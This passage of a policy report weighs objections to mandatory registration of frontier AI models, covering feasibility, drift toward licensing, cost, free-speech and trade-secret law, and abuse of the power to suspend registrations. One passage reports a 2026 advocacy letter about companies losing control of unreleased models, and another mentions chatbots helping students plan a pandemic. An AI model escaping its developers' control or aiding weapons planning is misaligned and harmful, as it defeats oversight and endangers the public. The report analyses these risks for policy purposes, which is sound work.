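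Political censorship also helps explain why officials want to test a chatbot before release. A recommendation algorithm mostly selects from existing posts, which the platform can screen. But a chatbot writes new text for each user, so officials can't review its answers in advance and instead test its responses to sample questions.

Other parts of the system would work without censorship. A democratic government could give each model a number, require products to display it, let app stores check it, and offer a shorter form for products built on a registered model. It could also keep the technical details confidential, as China does. Officials could replace the pre-release questions about ideology with tests of whether a model helps people make weapons, but they would then be using the registry to decide which models were safe enough to sell.

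## What are the strongest objections to mandatory registration?

Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar co-wrote the 2023 proposal for a national registry and, with ten others, the most detailed critique of the idea, which a law review published in December 2024. Other critics object to where registration might lead, how little it would prevent, what it would cost or how a hostile government might use it.

### Feasibility

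Guha, Lawrence and colleagues (2024), in *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, find serious problems with four ways to regulate AI: disclosure, registration, licensing and auditing. For each one, they ask whether the technical methods exist, whether an agency could run it, and whether it would reduce the harm that prompted it.

An agency has to know which models the law covers before it can act against a developer that fails to register. Researchers have no agreed way to measure catastrophic risk, so officials would struggle to apply a threshold for dangerous abilities consistently. A model's abilities can also grow after release, when someone trains it further, finds a better way to prompt it or connects it to other software, so a model that officials rightly exempted could later cross the threshold. Size and compute are easier to measure, but Guha and colleagues expected better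 training methods to make those thresholds outdated, which has since begun to happen. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that a statute would have to define training compute, including whether to count failed training runs or generating artificial training data.

Companies also design products around thresholds. When the United States restricted exports of powerful AI chips to China, Nvidia made a slower chip that fell just below the limit. Guha and colleagues point out that regulators must decide whether such a response defeats the rule or fulfils it. A slower chip is at least less useful for training large models, but a developer that trains a slightly smaller model to avoid registering may not have made it any safer, and officials would know nothing about the model.

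One objection to mandatory registration is that it might not be enforced. Its best evidence comes from medical research. American law requires the sponsors of many clinical trials to report results to a federal database, and those who report late can be fined thousands of dollars a day. A study of a sample of trials found that almost 55% had broken the reporting rules, yet health officials had avoided punishing anyone. The federal government did little better at listing its own AI systems. A 2020 executive order told agencies to publish inventories, but at most half of those known to use AI did so. Customs and Border Protection at first refused to classify its facial scanning as AI.

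Officials might not enforce mandatory registration. Clinical-trial officials had the power to impose fines and didn't use it, and a small AI registry office that relied on developers to explain their technology might be just as reluctant. This could happen even though a registry of frontier models would have far fewer entries than the clinical-trials database, and a compute threshold would avoid arguments over what counts as AI.

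Guha and colleagues also worry about the number of models. Hugging Face hosted over 120,000 when they wrote. Hardly any would reach 10^26 operations, but the 2024 design's lower threshold for high-risk fields is more of a problem. If someone showed that a popular open-weight model made cyber-attacks easier, developers might have to register thousands of adapted versions too. A statute could exempt people who make small changes to a registered model. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines do something similar, generally treating a company that modifies a model as a new provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute.

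Registration could even reduce what officials know about large models. Much of what is publicly known about these models comes from academics and volunteers who study open ones, and burdensome filing rules would slow their work. Guha and colleagues want governments to enlist these researchers.

Guha and colleagues also doubt that registering models is the best way to prevent some harms. After a 2023 classroom exercise at MIT, researchers reported that chatbots could help students without scientific training plan a pandemic. Guha and colleagues found substantially similar pointers on Wikipedia, and suggested investigating laboratories that might supply dangerous genetic material. Their comparison is weak evidence about the far more capable models of 2026. Investigating laboratories is still sensible, though, and a government could do it with or without a registry.

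The 2024 design addresses some of these concerns. Its narrow coverage and name-only updates should keep the number of filings manageable and avoid delaying security fixes, but they do much less to help officials check whether filings are true.

*Position* (2024), a paper on the need for technical expertise in government, also lists mandatory registration among policies that could backfire if poorly designed, but it cites Guha and colleagues for this and adds no independent evidence.

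Guha and colleagues see benefits in registration as well. Hedge funds misreported less after they had to register, and AI developers might similarly keep better records. Regulators could also have developers register safety tests before running them, as medical researchers do with trials. This would stop developers from leaving results they dislike out of their entries, though they could still choose not to run a test at all.

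Some critics of mandatory registration first recommend a system for reporting accidents and other harmful incidents, which they think would require limited technical capacity. But they acknowledge that without registration, officials may struggle to tell which model a report concerns or which developer to contact. Incident reporting would therefore work better with a basic register.

### Drift towards licensing

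One objection is that a registry would be a "foot in the door" for excessive regulation. McKernon and colleagues deny this of their proposal, and say that new rules should follow only where evidence shows a clear need. But directly below the denial, they include licences and compulsory off-switches in a list of the registry's later uses, and elsewhere they mention pausing a model's development in extreme cases. They also describe the registry as mainly a support for future regulation, and say that avoiding such regulation is one reason for developers not to register.

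The denial therefore rules out licences only until officials have good safety tests. That may reassure a developer that would accept licences at that point, but one that opposes licences altogether has reason to oppose the registry too.

A register can turn into a licensing system, as happened with pesticides. In 1947, Congress first required manufacturers to register them. If officials objected to a product, its maker could still register it "under protest" and keep selling it. Congress ended that option in 1964, and in 1972 it barred the registration of products with unreasonable adverse effects on the environment. The Environmental Protection Agency still calls the process registration, but Guha and colleagues note that the agency weighs a product's costs and benefits before approving it.

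Company registration developed in the opposite direction. Early American companies needed a charter from a legislature, which could refuse. During the nineteenth century, states replaced charters with a routine filing open to almost anyone.

Congress made each change to pesticide law openly, over 25 years. China's internet regulator turned filing into approval much faster, by withholding the filing numbers that chatbots needed. An American agency would find that harder, especially since the Supreme Court ruled in 2024 that judges should no longer defer to agencies' readings of ambiguous laws. Congress could make it harder still by stating that the registry does not give the agency power to require approval.

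Politicians also don't need a registry to introduce licences. The MONITOR Act would go straight to requiring approval before release. According to the Hoover Institution, President Trump withdrew a more ambitious draft order, then signed one that rules out compulsory licensing. In both cases, politicians' views about licensing mattered more than whether a registry already existed.

### Too little protection

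Other critics think registration would do too little. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reports that industry, civil society and labour groups opposed the June 2026 draft that preceded the FRONTIER Act. One safety group said the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The draft required more than registration, so this complaint applies even more strongly to a registry alone.

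The registry proposed in 2024 wouldn't list unreleased models, and it wouldn't stop a developer from releasing a dangerous model after filing the form. The September 2026 letter from ARI and its allies, including Consumer Reports and Common Cause, asks for binding standards and for independent evaluations of models before companies use them internally or release them. The signatories accuse companies of not being fully open about incidents in which they lost control of unreleased models.

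Buyers may also mistake registration for government approval. Guha and colleagues describe a similar problem with food labels. In 1994, government auditors found that the accuracy of nutrition information on about 500,000 labels would depend largely on the food industry because officials did so little testing. Securities law partly addresses the confusion between registration and approval by making it illegal to tell investors that registration means the government has approved an investment. A registry law could ban the same claim about AI models and require a warning on the public lookup page.

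Proponents reply that officials need information before they can set sound standards. Sponsors of the December 2026 bills are more willing to act, and Hashim and colleagues report that all three bills would let the government block dangerous models. Even so, a register that opened before those powers took effect would give evaluators an initial list of models.

The value of an interim registry depends on whether stronger laws are likely to follow soon. In September 2026, Senator John Kennedy was preparing a bill to require an AI "kill switch", and Senators Bernie Sanders and Josh Hawley had their own proposals. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* that senators said none of the three was advancing. A registry may be the most Congress can pass if it remains stuck, but a separate registry would add little if Congress is ready to require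 approval for new models, since the approving agency would have to keep its own list.

Some safety advocates may fear that lawmakers would pass a registry and consider the problem solved. The pesticide register suggests that lawmakers would eventually go further, though Congress took 25 years to strengthen it. It is also hard to argue both that a registry would lead to licensing and that no stronger rules would follow it. Safety advocates have a reason to support even a weak registry if registries tend to grow stronger, and developers have less to fear from one if they don't.

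### Cost and market power

Stanford HAI's *AI Regulatory Alignment* (2023), a policy brief by the team behind the law-review article, warns that licensing could impede safety research and leave a few rich companies with most of the market. It says many of its concerns about licensing also apply to registration. Guha and colleagues add that some companies may support regulation because it would burden their rivals. Hadfield has worked for OpenAI, so it is fair to ask whether this motive lies behind support for the registry.

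Filing itself would cost a leading developer very little. The Commerce Department's 2024 estimate for its proposed quarterly reports comes to about 333 hours a year for each of 15 companies. At an assumed $200 an hour, that is about $67,000, or 0.13% of the cost of a $50 million training run. A registry entry might take more or less work, because it would contain different information and need only two reviews a year.

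Proponents also reply that few companies would have to register. Ball and Ramakrishnan counted between five and ten American firms at the frontier in 2025. McKernon and colleagues ask regulators to take care with start-ups if smaller firms later have to register, and Hadfield writes that filing shouldn't be a major burden on developers of any size.

The reply is convincing for general-purpose models above 10^26 operations. It doesn't apply to the ten-person start-up behind the hypothetical biology model C, which would have to register under the lower threshold. For a firm that size, 333 hours of paperwork would be a much greater burden. A shorter form for small firms would help, provided it still covered security and tests for dangerous abilities.

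Customers could bear most of the burden, but neither the department's estimate nor the reply includes them. If a million American businesses each spent half an hour a year checking registrations, the total would be 500,000 hours, or 100 times the department's estimate for all developers combined. Ball and Ramakrishnan make a related argument that laws regulating the use of AI can discourage businesses from adopting it and so hurt developers indirectly. But software could do most of the checking, and Congress could exempt small businesses that buy through a large platform.

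Buyers who check for registration might also favour established developers. A hospital's lawyers may insist on a registration number even when the law exempts the model, because choosing a registered model is easier to defend if something goes wrong. Small developers would then have to register exempt models anyway or lose sales. An official certificate of exemption would reduce this pressure.

Filing costs too little to keep many competitors out of the market. Requiring approval before release would be a much greater obstacle, since a start-up could run out of money while waiting for a decision. A registry would have a similar effect only if officials delayed accepting forms, so the law should make registration effective as soon as a developer files.

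### Compelled speech and trade secrets

The First Amendment limits the government's power to compel speech, and developers could argue that a mandatory registration form violates it. The Supreme Court has allowed some compulsory commercial disclosures. In 1985 it upheld a rule requiring lawyers to include factual, uncontroversial information about fees in their advertisements. In 2018 it read that exception narrowly when it ruled against California's compulsory notices at pregnancy clinics.

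Keeping the registry confidential should help the government defend it against a claim that registration is compelled speech. In 2011 a federal appeals court in Washington rejected such a claim from an investment manager that objected to reporting its holdings to the Securities and Exchange Commission, partly because the commission was the only audience. AI developers would likewise be reporting plain facts to a regulator, such as a model's compute and number of parameters.

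Promising confidentiality doesn't always make a disclosure rule lawful, however. In 2021 the Supreme Court struck down a California rule that required charities to tell the state who their major donors were. The state had promised to keep the names private but had leaked some, and it rarely used the forms to start investigations. The case concerned freedom of association, which a list of training data doesn't obviously threaten. But the ruling suggests that a disclosure rule is more likely to survive a legal challenge if the government protects the information and can show that it uses it.

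In a 2024 case closer to the registry, a federal appeals court upheld an order blocking a California law that made online businesses write reports on how their services might expose children to harmful content. The reports were confidential, but the court objected that businesses had to give opinions about speech and plan how to reduce the risks. A model registry could face the same objection if it asked developers to predict how their chatbots might harm society. Questions about completed tests and their results would be legally safer. Hadfield's list includes what a developer knows about a model's risks, so a statute would need to define that item narrowly.

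The ban on unregistered models could also face a free-speech challenge from people who publish weights without charge. In 2002 the Supreme Court struck down an Ohio village's rule that door-to-door canvassers obtain a permit, even though permits were free and officials issued them routinely. A researcher might argue that posting weights online is also speech. Some courts have protected computer code on that basis, but the status of weights is unsettled. Congress could reduce the risk by applying the ban only to commercial sale and use, but that would weaken a registry's already limited control over open-weight models.

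Developers could also claim that the government had taken their property by publishing their trade secrets. In a 1984 case about the pesticide register, the Supreme Court held that trade secrets in a company's filings can be property. If the government promised to keep them confidential and then published them, it might owe compensation. Congress should therefore decide which facts the public may see before developers make their first filings.

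### Punishment through the register

Hadfield proposes the power to suspend a model's registration as a safety measure. An administration could also use that power against a company that criticised the president or refused a government contract.

Governments have used regulatory power to pressure companies before. The National Rifle Association claimed that the head of New York's Department of Financial Services had pressed insurers to cut ties with it because of its views on guns. In 2024 the Supreme Court unanimously let the case proceed, holding that officials may not use such pressure to punish speech. The same department now runs New York's register of AI developers, though it has no express power to suspend a registration.

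Anthropic was in a similar position in early 2026, when the US Defense Department labelled it a supply-chain risk after it refused to drop limits on using its models for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. A federal judge in California temporarily blocked the measures in March, finding that they were probably retaliation, but an appeals court in Washington declined in April to suspend a related designation. Courts can therefore protect a company, but not always or immediately. If a developer earned $40 billion a year from one model, suspending that model for a month could cost it more than $3 billion, even if it later won in court.

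Officials might be able to single out a company without inventing a danger. The 2024 form requires so much detail that they could probably find an omission in any entry, then suspend one company for it while only sending others a reminder. Giving companies time to correct mistakes would help, but the law should also require officials to treat similar mistakes alike.

The rules for food factories are a better model than Hadfield's broad wording. The FDA can suspend a factory's registration only if its food has a reasonable probability of causing serious harm or death. The head of the agency must sign the order personally and offer a hearing within two business days. Congress added the power in 2011, and the agency first used it in 2012, against a peanut-butter maker linked to a salmonella outbreak. AI officials would find it harder to show that a model was dangerous, because they would have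 no test as simple as checking food for bacteria, and that uncertainty would make abuse of the power easier to hide.

Congress could also omit the power to suspend registrations. Officials would still receive developers' information and could fine those that didn't file, but they would need a separate law to stop the use of a dangerous model. The July version of the FRONTIER Act takes this approach by keeping its emergency orders separate from registration. A vindictive government could still abuse such orders, and it could abuse a licensing system by delaying licences without giving a reason. A register without the power to suspend would give it less leverage than either.

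### Ranking the objections

The table lists the objections from most to least damaging.

| Objection | Effect on the registry | Does it apply to the alternatives? |
|---|---|---|
| Officials could punish companies by suspending models | Defeats an open-ended power to suspend | Yes, to licences and blocking orders |
| Registration stops no dangerous model | Defeats the registry as a substitute for safety rules | Yes to disclosure, no to licences |
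| Officials can't reliably check entries | Calls for inspections or outside audits | Yes, to all of them |
| Thresholds miss important models | Calls for regular updates or coverage of whole companies | Yes, to most rules aimed at particular models |
| The form compels speech | Limits it mainly to facts and completed tests | Yes, especially to public disclosure |
| Filing and checking protect large companies | Calls for short forms and easier buyer checks | Yes, and licences would cost more |
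| Registration leads to licensing | Calls for a clear limit on the agency's powers | Licences need no register first |

None of the objections defeats the case for a basic duty to tell the government about a model. The first two are the strongest because better administration wouldn't solve them. A well-run agency could still abuse a loosely worded power, and an accurate register could still contain a dangerous model that officials had no authority to stop. Giving officials that authority would answer the second objection but make the first more serious, so Congress would have to define when they could use it.
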